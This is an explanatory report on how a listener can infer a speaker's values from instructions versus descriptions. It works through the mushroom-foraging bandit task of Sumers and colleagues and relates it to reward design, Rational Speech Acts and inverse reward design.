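# Instructions and descriptions as evidence about what a speaker values

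## What does an instruction tell a listener, and what does a description tell?

A speaker giving an instruction names an action to take ("take the spotted red one"), while a speaker giving a description says how much some feature of the world is worth ("green ones are good"). Parents, guides and managers mix the two, and a listener who wants to act well can learn from either. Since about 2020, a small group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, many of them at Princeton University, has been working out mathematically what a listener can learn from each. They treat both as evidence about the speaker's reward function, the rule that assigns a value to every possible action.

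This question matters partly because engineers find it hard to write reward functions that capture what they want. In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, and engineers usually have to supply the function that defines that reward. Most people find talking easier than writing down numerical scores. Earlier research on agents that take language as input dealt mostly with instructions. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) compared instructions with descriptions, using a task small enough that they could calculate exactly what each does for a listener.

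### The mushroom task

The task is foraging for mushrooms. There are nine kinds, one for each pairing of a colour (green, red or blue) with a texture (spotted, solid or striped). Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2. Spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a coded version of the group's models, lists the same six numbers. A mushroom's value is the sum of its two features:

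| | Green (+2) | Red (0) | Blue (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotted (+1)** | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| **Solid (0)** | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Striped (−1)** | +1 | −1 | −3 |

That table defines the whole reward function, R(a, w) = w · φ(a), where φ(a) is a list of six ones and zeros recording which features mushroom a has, and w is the list of the six feature values. A listener who knows all of w can work out what every mushroom is worth. A listener who knows only one entry, such as the value of green, knows something about three mushrooms but not the full value of any of them. This depends on a mushroom's value being the sum of its feature values, so that spots add one point whatever the mushroom's color.

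On each occasion, the forager finds a patch of three mushrooms of different kinds and picks one. The nine kinds make 84 possible patches. A forager who knew the table and always picked the best mushroom available would earn 1.75 per patch on average, while one who picked at random would earn 0.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of task a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In a multi-armed bandit, a player faces several levers with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying new levers against pulling the best one found so far. In the contextual version, the payoff depends on the options' features, so a lesson about those features can apply to new options. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with bananas in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, where the group first turned such a bandit into a game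 for a speaker and a listener. An animal that learns "yellow is good, brown is bad" can use the lesson on the next banana, which it couldn't do if it had learned only about one particular banana.

A contextual bandit is also a one-step problem. The mushroom the forager takes from one patch doesn't affect which patch comes next, so the forager doesn't need to plan ahead, and the only difficulty is not knowing what the mushrooms are worth.

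In the mushroom task, the listener is a forager, and the speaker knows the six feature values and can see the patch in front of them both. The speaker makes one utterance. The listener then makes H choices, the first in the visible patch and the rest in patches neither of them has seen. H, the horizon, measures how much autonomy the listener has. At H = 1, the speaker is like a guide who walks beside the forager and can speak again before the next pick. At a large H, the speaker is more like someone teaching an evening class, whose students will go into the woods on their own. The horizon considerably affects which kind of utterance a helpful speaker should choose.

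### What a literal listener does with each

To define precisely what instructions and descriptions mean, Sumers and colleagues start with a literal listener, a deliberately simplified hearer who uses the fixed meanings of the words and doesn't consider why the speaker chose them.

There are nine possible instructions, one for each mushroom. A literal listener who hears "take the spotted red one" takes the spotted red mushroom if the patch contains it, and otherwise picks one of the patch's three mushrooms with equal probability. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. An instruction is a partial policy because it covers only some situations. Any particular mushroom appears in 28 of the 84 patches, so the instruction doesn't help the literal listener in the other two thirds.

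The literal listener also draws no conclusions about value from an instruction. Most people, if told to take the spotted red mushroom, would begin to suspect that spots or the color red are good. The literal listener does not even conclude that the spotted red mushroom is worth having. If it is then offered a spotted green mushroom, a solid red one and a striped blue one, with values ranging from +3 down to −3, it chooses at random.

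A description changes the listener's beliefs about the value of a feature. The speaker picks one of the six features and assigns it one of five values, from −2 to +2, so there are 30 possible descriptions. Before hearing one, the literal listener considers all five values equally likely for each feature and treats the features as independent, which makes all 15,625 possible reward functions equally probable. On hearing "green is +2", the listener rules out every reward function in which green has some other value. The remaining 3,125 are still equally probable, so the listener's beliefs about red, blue and the three textures do not change, and the expected value of each is still 0.

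It remains to get from beliefs to a choice. Write r(a) for the reward that the listener now expects from mushroom a, averaging over the reward functions still in play. The probability of taking a from the patch is then

P(a) = exp(β · r(a)) / Σ exp(β · r(b)),

where the sum runs over every mushroom b in the patch. This rule is a softmax. Better-looking options get more probability, but worse-looking ones keep a little, and the number β sets how sharply the listener favours the best. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the listener comes closer and closer to always taking the mushroom with the highest expected reward. Sumers and colleagues hold β at 3 for the listener throughout.

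Suppose the patch holds a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). After the instruction "take the spotted red one", the literal listener always takes it. After the description "spotted is +1", the listener expects 1 from the spotted mushroom and 0 from each of the others. The softmax weights are exp(3), or about 20, for the spotted mushroom and 1 for each of the others, so the listener takes the spotted mushroom 91% of the time. After "blue is −2", the listener almost never takes the blue mushroom but is equally likely to take either red one. "Green is +2" is true but doesn't help the listener choose, because no mushroom in this patch is green.

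In the patch with the spotted green, solid red and striped blue mushrooms, the instruction doesn't help the same listener, because the spotted red mushroom is absent. A listener told "Spotted is +1" again makes the best choice 91% of the time. A listener told "Green is +2", which didn't help in the earlier patch, now makes the best choice more than 99% of the time.

A description affects the literal listener's choice in any patch where some mushrooms have the feature and others lack it, which is true of 63 of the 84 patches for each of the six features. An instruction affects the choice in only 28. But a description is less precise. A listener who knows only that green is worth +2 has no basis for choosing between a spotted green mushroom and a striped green one, although the spotted one is worth three times as much. An instruction can always single out one mushroom, even from all nine.

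Under these definitions, the literal listener believes whatever value the speaker attaches to a feature, true or not. If the speaker had claimed in the first patch that spotted was worth +2, the listener would have taken the spotted red mushroom more than 99% of the time instead of 91%, so in this model a speaker who cares only about good choices has some reason to exaggerate. Sumers and colleagues also explicitly assume that the speaker and listener agree on what "spotted" and "green" refer to, and they leave the learning of word meanings to other work.

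### Choosing words as reward design

The speaker's problem in this task closely resembles one that reinforcement learning researchers had already named. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked what makes a reward function a good one to build into an agent. They had in mind animals, whose built-in rewards evolved, and they distinguished the fitness function, which scores how well an agent's life has gone, from the reward function, which the agent learns from. Their optimal reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness over some range of environments.

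The best reward to give an agent can differ from what its designer wants. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Water contributed nothing directly to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, the best penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more heavily than being hungry alone (−0.01). Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. So a designer who wanted only a well-fed agent would do better to penalise thirst as well.

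In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) stated the problem for human engineers. A designer has a true reward function in mind but gives the agent a proxy, and tries to choose one that will lead the agent to behave in ways that score well on the true function. They also noted that a designer choosing a proxy is in the same position as a speaker choosing words.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) started from that likeness in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. The true reward function is the table of mushroom values, the agent is the literal listener, and the utterance is the proxy. After "green is +2", the listener behaves as if every green mushroom were worth 2 and everything else were worth 0, which is wrong for seven of the nine mushrooms. But the speaker is trying to get the listener to pick mushrooms with a high true value, not to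 pass on an accurate table, and a crude proxy can do that very well.

Instructions fit the scheme a little less neatly, because an instruction sets the listener's policy directly without changing their beliefs about value. Still, one can write an instruction as a proxy reward that gives a very large value to the spotted red mushroom and 0 to the other eight. A listener who maximised this reward would act like the literal listener, taking the named mushroom where possible and being indifferent otherwise. No assignment of values to the six separate features could produce this pattern, because any value given to "spotted" or "red" would also count towards other spotted or red mushrooms. A literal instruction, unlike a description, therefore gives the listener no information about the rest of the table.

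At a horizon of one, the speaker's problem exactly matches reward design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define reward design for a single environment that the designer has in view, and a speaker with a horizon of one cares only about the visible patch. At longer horizons, the speaker must also consider patches that nobody has seen yet. Sumers and colleagues present this as an extension of reward design. It does extend Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2017 definition, but Singh and colleagues had already scored reward functions over a distribution of environments.

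### The Rational Speech Acts framework

The remaining ideas come from the study of language. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed a model of how listeners read more into an utterance than its literal meaning. It has grown into a family of models called Rational Speech Acts, each a chain of three idealised people. A literal listener takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words by working out how the literal listener would interpret them, and a pragmatic listener infers what would have led the speaker to choose them. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) illustrates the chain with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, one of which the speaker wants to pick out with a single word. A literal listener who hears "blue" thinks the two blue objects equally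 likely. A speaker who meant the circle would therefore have been twice as likely to say "circle" as "blue", while one who meant the blue square would have been equally likely to say "blue" or "square". So a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. In this example, as in most models of the family, the speaker aims to give the listener a true belief. Sumers and colleagues keep the chain but have the speaker choose whatever words will bring the listener the most reward, a change that *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) has since adopted for a model of how people explain causes. The pragmatic listener in the mushroom task therefore infers what the six features are worth rather than which object the speaker meant.

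## When does a helpful speaker instruct, and when describe?

To draw inferences from a speaker's words, a pragmatic listener needs some idea of how speakers choose them. In the model Sumers and colleagues propose, the speaker predicts what a literal listener would do after hearing each possible utterance and favours the utterances that lead to the most reward. Whether the speaker instructs or describes depends on how much of that reward comes from the patch in view and how much from later patches.

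### Present utility, future utility and the horizon

The present utility of an utterance u is the average reward it brings in the visible patch:

U_present(u) = Σ P(a | u) · R(a),

where the sum runs over the three mushrooms in the patch, P(a | u) is the probability that the literal listener takes mushroom a after hearing u, and R(a) is what a is really worth. The speaker uses the listener's incomplete beliefs to predict the choice, and the true table to score it.

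This sum includes the bad mushrooms as well as the good one. In their 2021 paper, Sumers and colleagues also tried a speaker who cares only about the chance that the listener takes the single best option. They had each speaker choose a description for a listener facing all nine options, then tested that description on patches of three. The speaker who cared only about the best option was indifferent between "green is +2" and an exaggerated claim about that option's other good feature, and its descriptions earned an average of 0.96 per patch. The speaker who maximised expected reward chose "green is +2", which earned 1.28.

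Future utility is the same quantity averaged over every patch the listener might meet:

U_future(u) = Σ U_present(u, s) · P(s),

where s runs over the 84 patches and P(s) is 1/84 for each. The speaker then combines the two according to the horizon:

U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u).

This is the expected reward per choice. At H = 1 only the visible patch matters. At H = 2 it has half the weight, and at H = 10 it has a tenth.

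The speaker chooses utterances with the same softmax rule that the listener uses to choose mushrooms. In the simulations, β is 10 for the speaker and 3 for the listener, so the speaker seldom chooses a clearly worse utterance.

### How well each kind of utterance carries over

The future utility of a literal instruction is easy to work out. (Figures from here on that carry no name are this report's own calculations from the group's equations.) Take "take the spotted green one", which names the best mushroom of all. In a third of patches the spotted green mushroom is there, and the listener earns 3. In the other two thirds the listener guesses. The nine mushrooms' values add up to zero, so the eight that remain without the spotted green one add up to −3, and a random pick from them earns −3/8 on average. The total is

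(1/3) · 3 + (2/3) · (−3/8) = 0.75.

By the same steps, an instruction naming any mushroom worth v has a future utility of v/3 − v/12, or v/4. So the highest future utility an instruction can have is 0.75, and "take the spotted red one" has 0.25.

"Green is +2" has a future utility of 1.28. In the 64 of 84 patches that contain a green mushroom, the listener almost always takes a green one, and green mushrooms are worth 2 on average. In the other 20, the listener guesses among red and blue ones and earns −1 on average. That gives (64 · 2 − 20)/84, or 1.29, which drops to 1.28 once the softmax listener's occasional slips are included. "Blue is −2" has a future utility of 0.96, because it steers the listener away from blue in all but the one patch that offers no alternative, and mushrooms that are not blue are worth 1 on average. The texture descriptions have lower future utilities because textures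 matter less in this world. "Spotted is +1" has a future utility of 0.56, and "striped is −1" has 0.43. "Red is 0" and "solid is 0" have a future utility of 0, because the literal listener already expected 0 and is left guessing.

Even the description "blue is −2" carries over better than any instruction, and "spotted is +1" carries over better than any except the one naming the spotted green mushroom.

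### One patch, worked through

Suppose the visible patch holds a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). With the instruction "take the spotted red one", the listener earns 1. "Blue is −2" rules out the worst option but leaves the listener undecided between the two red ones, so the average reward is about 0.50. "Green is +2" doesn't apply to any mushroom in this patch, so the listener guesses among all three, and the striped blue one lowers the average to −0.67.

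The table shows how the three utterances compare as the horizon grows, with the best of them in bold.

| | Present | Future | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 | H = 5 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Take the spotted red one"** | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| **"Blue is −2"** | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | **0.73** | **0.80** | **0.84** | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| **"Green is +2"** | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.79 | **0.89** | **1.08** |

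The instruction is best only when the listener will make a single choice. If even one unseen patch is still to come, the speaker does better to warn against blue. From H = 5, the best thing to say is "green is +2", which does not help at all with the mushrooms in front of the listener. Compared with the warning about blue, it loses 1.16 in the visible patch and gains 0.32 in each later one, so four later patches are enough to make up the loss.

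No other true utterance beats these three at any horizon. "Spotted is +1" comes closest: it earns 0.77 in the visible patch, but at H = 2 it averages 0.67, behind the warning about blue. (If the speaker may exaggerate, "spotted is +2" takes the lead at H = 2.)

The speaker switches gradually from one utterance to the next because it chooses by softmax. At H = 5, the scores for green and blue are so close that the speaker is only about 1.2 times as likely to mention green as blue. In the earlier workshop version of the model, Sumers and colleagues scored an utterance by its total reward over all H choices, without dividing by H. This keeps the same ranking but widens the gaps between scores, so the same speaker would mention green about three times as often as blue.

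Sumers and colleagues' published simulation of a single patch shows the same pattern. At short horizons, their speaker used instructions and descriptions that pointed to the spotted red mushroom. As the horizon lengthened, it switched to saying that blue was bad, and finally to describing green, which was irrelevant to the patch in view.

### All 84 patches

Sumers and colleagues tested whether this holds generally by repeating the simulation starting from each of the 84 patches, for horizons from 1 to 10. They compared speakers who could only instruct, speakers who could only describe, and speakers who could do either.

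At a horizon of one (H = 1), the speakers who could only instruct reached the theoretical maximum of 1.75, because an instruction can always pick out the best mushroom in view. With only three mushrooms to choose from, descriptions can do almost as well. In the group's 2021 simulations, the best available description, true or false, scored 1.67 in the visible patch. Almost all of the difference comes from nine of the 84 patches, in which the best mushroom shares its colour with one neighbour and its texture with the other. In a patch with a spotted green, a solid green and a spotted red mushroom, "green" and "spotted" each fit two of the three, so no description of a single feature can isolate the spotted green one. In the other 75 patches, some description can single out the best mushroom, or one of two that tie for best.

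The gap is much wider at longer horizons, and it favours descriptions. A speaker who says "green is +2" every time, without looking at the patch, averages 1.28 over the 84 patches at every horizon. A speaker who always names the best mushroom in view averages 1.75 at H = 1, but only 1.09 at H = 2 and 0.77 at H = 4, because each instruction is worth only a quarter as much in later patches as in the present one. A good describer does better than the speaker who always says "green is +2", since it can choose a description that also helps in the present patch.

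In the workshop version, Sumers and colleagues report that speakers who could use both instructions and descriptions used only descriptions when H was greater than 2. Checking each patch gives the same threshold even if the speaker is limited to true descriptions. At H = 2, an instruction is still best in some patches. If all three mushrooms in view are green, for instance, an instruction to take the spotted one averages 1.88 per choice, while the best true description, "spotted is +1", averages 1.71. From H = 3 onwards, some true description beats every instruction in every patch, though in the all-green patch only by 1.52 to 1.50.

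At long horizons, a speaker who can only instruct has to trade off the visible patch against future ones. The instruction that carries over best names the spotted green mushroom, but two thirds of patches don't have one, and naming an absent mushroom leaves the listener guessing in the visible patch. Take a patch with a solid green, a solid red and a striped blue mushroom. At H = 10, naming the solid green one averages 0.65 and naming the absent spotted green one averages 0.64, so the speaker still slightly prefers the instruction that serves the visible patch, even though nine of the ten choices will happen elsewhere. Across their simulations, Sumers and colleagues found that even at H = 10, speakers limited to instructions did noticeably better in the visible patch than in future ones, while speakers limited to descriptions did nearly equally well in both.

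### More mushrooms to choose from

Sumers and colleagues note that a patch of only three mushrooms favours descriptions. When they raised the number to five, instructions fared better at short horizons, and across a range of patch sizes their speaker chose instructions more often as the number of options grew. They say this is because a description often cannot single out the best mushroom in a large patch, while an instruction still can. With all nine mushrooms in view, each colour and each texture is shared by three of them. "Green is +2" then earns about 1.99, because the listener picks one of the three green mushrooms more or less at random, while "take the spotted green one" earns 3.

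There is a second reason, which affects future utility too. The more mushrooms a patch holds, the more likely it is to include the one that the speaker named. With k mushrooms per patch, the v/4 from before becomes v(k − 1)/8. The future utility of the best instruction and the best description then changes as follows:

| Mushrooms per patch | "Take the spotted green one" | "Green is +2" |
|---|---|---|
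| **3** | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| **5** | 1.50 | 1.84 |
| **7** | 2.25 | 1.98 |
| **9** | 3.00 | 1.99 |

As patches grow, the value of the description levels off near 2, the average worth of a green mushroom. The value of the instruction keeps rising and overtakes it at patches of seven. With patches that large, a speaker planning for the distant future would do better to name the best mushroom than to describe the best feature.

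That reversal is possible only because the world has so few kinds of mushroom. If there were N kinds, with values that again averaged zero, an instruction naming one worth v would have a future utility of v(k − 1)/(N − 1). As a fraction of v, this rises with the patch size k and falls as the number of kinds grows. With six colours and six textures there would be 36 kinds, and in patches of three an instruction's future utility would be 2/35 of v, or about 6%, instead of a quarter.

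An experiment with artificial agents supports the same conclusion about variety, although it compared language with demonstrations, not with instructions. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, trained pairs of neural networks, a teacher and a student, on a version of this task with colours and shapes. Some teachers sent strings of symbols whose meaning the pair developed in training. Others sent two demonstrations, each showing three objects and which of them to pick. The teachers never saw the set of objects that the student would face, so they had to prepare it for any set, as a speaker with a very long horizon does. On reward tables that they had not met in training, students taught by demonstration did better when there were three colours and three shapes, but students taught through language did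 better when there were four or more of each. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because possible demonstrations multiply much faster than useful generalisations such as "red is good". From the smallest of their worlds to the largest, the number of possible sets of three objects grows from 84 to 7,140, while the number of separate colours and shapes only doubles, from 6 to 12.

### What the result depends on

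Several aspects of the mushroom task help produce the switch from instructions to descriptions. One is that a mushroom's value is the sum of its feature values, which descriptions rely on. If green were good only on spotted mushrooms and bad on the rest, a listener told "green is +2" would choose badly in many patches, and the description's future utility would fall. The v/4 rule for instructions would still hold, since it applies to any nine values that average zero.

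The model also limits the speaker to one utterance. A guide who could speak twice in the worked patch wouldn't have to choose between pointing out the spotted red mushroom for now and explaining what green is worth for later. Four true descriptions, of green, blue, spotted and striped, would teach the literal listener the whole table of feature values, since it already expects red and solid to be worth 0. Sumers and colleagues list longer exchanges among their model's omissions.

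They also mention leaving out instructions at different levels of abstraction, and this omission affects how to read the whole comparison. Every instruction in the model names one exact kind of mushroom, while every description covers three kinds. If the speaker could say "take green ones", a literal listener would take a green mushroom wherever there was one and guess otherwise. That listener would earn 1.29 in the average patch, slightly more than after "green is +2". Similarly, "leave the blue ones" would serve the same purpose as "blue is −2". For a literal listener, then, an utterance carries over better when it covers more situations, and it makes little difference whether it is a command or a statement about value. Everyday speech often follows the model's pattern of narrow instructions and broad descriptions, but plenty of instructions are general, such as "always wear gloves".

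Another assumption is that patches are independent. A forager who chooses poorly loses one mushroom, but a wrong turn on a journey can spoil every step after it. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied a task more like the journey. Fifty people each wrote messages for 24 grid maps to help a partner, who could see only nearby squares, find a hidden treasure. The researchers distinguished policy information, which is guidance about what to do ("go up twice"), from value information, which is guidance about where the goal lay ("top-left corner"). This is close to the difference between an instruction and a description, although the value information here concerns a place rather than a feature.

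By the researchers' keyword count, about 75% of the messages contained step-by-step directions, about 75% contained information about the goal, and 58% contained both. Messages were no longer for distant treasures than for near ones, but they were much longer for maps full of corridors and dead ends, where a mistake has worse consequences. When other people followed a selection of the messages, those whose message said what to do took 25 steps on average, against 34 for those whose message did not. Raters gave messages with only goal information an average of 25 for helpfulness, against 62 for messages with only directions and 64 for messages with both. Adding the goal to directions made no statistically significant difference overall, but it mattered more on the harder maps, where people who stray from the directions need some way to recover. Each message was for a single map, so the experiment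 did not test how well either kind carries over to new ones. The results suggest that when a single task takes many dependent steps, a speaker has reason to give directions and describe the goal together, even with no later task in mind.

The most important assumption is that a listener guesses when the named mushroom is missing. Sumers and colleagues told the people who played the guide that tourists would do this, so their experiment does not test the assumption. In a later simulation, the listener also learned from the mushrooms it picked, and when the named mushroom was missing, it used that experience instead of guessing.

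People who can't supply what someone asked for usually offer a substitute that suits the request. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) had participants play a bartender in a café that had only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and answer questions such as "Do you have iced tea?" The most common reply offered only the iced coffee, and hardly anyone offered only the Chardonnay. A second experiment kept the available items the same but varied the reason for the request, and participants changed their offers to suit the reason. The participants were answering questions rather than carrying out orders, but someone sent to fetch iced tea would probably choose a substitute in a similar way.

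The future utility of an instruction rises from 0.25v to 0.46v if the listener, when the named mushroom is missing, takes whichever one shares a feature with it and guesses only if none or several do. "Take the spotted red one" is then worth 0.46, still far below either colour description, but "take the spotted green one" is worth 1.39, more than the 1.28 of "green is +2". The spotted green instruction works even in the patch from the worked example, which has no such mushroom, because the listener takes the spotted red one as the nearest match. The instruction earns 1 there, as much as naming the spotted red mushroom, and beats every true description at every horizon. To this listener, it works as a hint that both green and spots are good, which is more than a description of one feature can convey.

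A speaker would get this benefit only by naming a mushroom that isn't in the patch, which would be a strange thing for a guide to do. If the speaker names only the best mushroom in view, its instructions have an average future utility of 0.81 with this more sensible listener and 0.44 with the guessing one. Descriptions still have a higher future utility, at 1.28, but the guessing rule accounts for nearly half of their lead with the guessing listener.

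## What can a listener infer about the speaker's reward?

A pragmatic listener considers every reward function the speaker might have and asks, for each one, how likely a speaker with those values would have been to say this. In the mushroom task there are 15,625 candidates. For each candidate w, the listener goes through four steps:

1. Suppose that w is the true table of feature values.
2. For each of the 39 possible utterances (nine instructions and 30 descriptions), work out how much reward it would bring a literal listener in the visible patch and in later ones, if w were true.
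3. Put those rewards through the speaker's softmax, and read off the probability of the utterance that the speaker actually chose.
4. Multiply that by P(w), the probability that the listener gave to w beforehand.

The listener then rescales the 15,625 results so that they add up to 1. In symbols,

L(w | u, s, H) ∝ S(u | w, s, H) · P(w),

where S is the probability that a speaker with reward function w and horizon H would say u on seeing patch s, and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bayes' rule. To pick a mushroom, the pragmatic listener uses the same softmax as the literal one, but with its new beliefs about what each mushroom is worth.

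An instruction now affects what the listener believes about colours and textures, so the listener no longer has to guess when the named mushroom is missing. The listener can also infer more from a description than its literal meaning. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a pragmatic listener who heard "green is +2" concluded that no texture was likely to be worth as much as +2 or as little as −2, because a speaker who knew of such a texture might well have mentioned it instead.

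### A stated reward as evidence

This kind of inference comes from *Inverse Reward Design*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tries out written reward functions in a training environment and tends to settle on one that produces good behaviour there. The robot should therefore treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, and consider which true reward functions would have led the designer to write it. If two true reward functions call for the same behaviour in the training environment, the robot can't tell from the written function which one is the designer's.

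Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example of inverse reward design is a robot that has to reach a target across a map. The designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that favours dirt. The robot then meets a map that is 5% lava. A robot that takes the written function literally will drive straight through the lava if that is the shortest way. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that, because the training map had no lava, the designer would have been equally satisfied with any value for it, so the value in the written function is not evidence of what the designer wants. When the researchers paired this inference with a cautious planner, which prepares for the worst reward function that is still plausible, the robot went around the lava. They acknowledge that the same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

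The pragmatic listener in the mushroom task makes the same inference from an utterance instead of a written reward function. Most people find it easier to use language than to write a reward function, and Sumers and colleagues point out that language also lets speakers refer to things that are not there. The robot in the lava example can find out that it knows nothing about lava, but someone standing on a lawn could tell it that lava is dangerous. But this only helps with dangers the speaker thinks of, and the designer in the example had forgotten that lava might exist.

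### Learning values from commands

Researchers had also been inferring rewards from commands, in two different ways. One is to learn what a command asks for. The survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) describes a 2015 system that learned to translate English commands into reward functions from demonstrations of the commands being carried out. The resulting reward function represents the task, such as getting to a particular room, rather than what the speaker cares about in general.

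The other way is to ask why the speaker gave this command and not another. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended this idea to almost anything a person might do around a robot, including correcting its movements and switching it off. The method requires a list of the options the person had and a rule for what each option would make the robot do. The robot then assumes that the person probably chose an option with a high reward. For example, if someone switches the robot off in a panic, the robot should conclude that whatever it was about to do was very bad, and avoid it in future.

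For language, Jeon and colleagues show that this gives the same model as Rational Speech Acts. Their example is the command "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. The command therefore suggests that the person wants the robot to carry on with its task and stay dry.

### Many reward functions fit one choice

Any method of this kind has to deal with the problem that many reward functions can explain the same choice. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons. If everything had the same value, any choice would be optimal. Doubling every value leaves the best choice unchanged. And two reward functions may call for the same choice in the situation observed.

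Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In the mushroom task, adding 1 to the value of every colour and subtracting 1 from the value of every texture leaves each mushroom's total value unchanged. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) argue in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner need not resolve differences that could never affect behaviour in any task. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat ambiguity as harmless for a given application if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result in that application.

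The harmful kind of ambiguity appears when the listener moves on to another patch. Suppose a patch holds one spotted red mushroom and one solid blue one, and the speaker wants the listener to take the spotted red one. The reason may be that spots are good or that blue is bad. If the next patch holds a spotted blue mushroom and a solid red one, a listener who thinks spots are good will take the blue one, while a listener who thinks blue is bad will take the red one.

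### A small update by hand

To work through this patch, suppose the listener thinks only two reward functions are possible, and equally likely. In one, spotted is worth +2 and every other feature is worth 0. In the other, blue is worth −2 and every other feature is worth 0. The speaker can say "take the spotted red one", "take the solid blue one", "spotted is +2" or "blue is −2". Later patches also hold two mushrooms each, so 36 patches are possible. As before, β is 10 for the speaker and 3 for the literal listener the speaker has in mind.

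A speaker with a horizon of two who knows that spots are good could say "Take the spotted red one", which earns 2 now. A later patch has a two-in-nine chance of containing the spotted red mushroom, which earns 2 again. Otherwise the literal listener guesses and earns 0.5 on average. The expected reward is therefore 0.83 in the later patch and 1.42 averaged over both patches. "Spotted is +2" also earns about 2 now, but it helps in every later patch that has a spotted mushroom, so it earns 1.16 later on average and 1.58 over both. "Blue is −2" earns about 2 now because it steers the listener to the right mushroom, but later it is no better than a guess, which earns 0.67, so it averages 1.33.

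The softmax turns these averages into the probabilities in the first column below. The same steps for a speaker who knows that blue is bad give the second column. The third column shows what the listener believes after hearing each utterance. (The speaker almost never says "take the solid blue one".)

| | Probability if spots are good | Probability if blue is bad | Listener's belief that spots are good |
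|---|---|---|---|
| **"Take the spotted red one"** | 15.3% | 10.7% | 59% |
| **"Spotted is +2"** | 78.2% | 6.9% | 92% |
| **"Blue is −2"** | 6.5% | 82.5% | 7% |

For the instruction, the last step is 0.153 / (0.153 + 0.107) = 0.59. The instruction therefore raises the listener's confidence in the right explanation only slightly, from 50% to 59%. A description of spots raises it to 92%.

Even the small shift from 50% to 59% depends on what else the speaker could have said. If the speaker had only the two instructions to choose from, "take the spotted red one" would be equally likely under either reward function, and the listener would stay at 50%. A pragmatic listener therefore needs to know the speaker's options as well as their aims. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes research from 2021 on learners that were wrong about which options a person had. Depending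 on the kind of mistake, the effect ranged from no loss of performance to a drastic loss.

The horizon matters even more. At a horizon of one, the speaker cares only about getting the listener to take the spotted red mushroom, which is worth 2 more than the solid blue one under either reward function. The instruction and the two descriptions all achieve this almost perfectly, so the speaker uses each about a third of the time whichever reward function is true. A pragmatic listener who knows this still gives each reward function 50% after hearing any of the three. Even "spotted is +2" is uninformative, because the speaker would be just as likely to say it if spots were worthless.

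### When the listener gets the horizon wrong

So far the listener has known the speaker's horizon. In their workshop paper, Sumers and colleagues first simulated this case and found that pragmatic inference improved the listener's choices in future patches. The gains over a literal listener were largest when the speaker had a short horizon, because such a speaker mostly gives instructions, which are of little use to that listener in other patches.

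People rarely say how far ahead they are thinking, so Sumers and colleagues simulated a speaker with a horizon of one and a listener who assumed horizons from one to ten. When the listener overestimated the speaker's horizon, it read too much into the words and did worse than a literal listener.

For example, suppose a patch has three blue mushrooms, and the best is the spotted one, worth −1. A speaker with a horizon of one might say "take the spotted blue one". Because all three are blue, the speaker's choice has nothing to do with the value of blue. But a listener who assumes a horizon of ten expects the speaker to be thinking mainly of other patches, and will count the instruction as evidence that blue is good. If that listener went so far as to take a blue mushroom wherever it found one, it would earn −1.29 per patch on average, compared with −0.25 for a literal listener.

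Current AI assistants make a similar mistake with preferences they have stored about a user. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight models on pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stayed the same, but the preference was relevant in only one. The models tended to apply it in both. Changing the prompt or how the preferences were presented did not eliminate the problem.

### Is it safer to assume that people are not teaching?

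Sumers and colleagues connect the overgeneralising listener with an earlier warning. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied robots that learn a reward function by watching a person. The person may be acting on their own preferences or choosing actions to teach the robot, and the robot has to assume one or the other. Milli and Dragan call the robot "literal" if it assumes that the person is not teaching. Unlike the literal listener in the mushroom task, this robot still infers a reward function.

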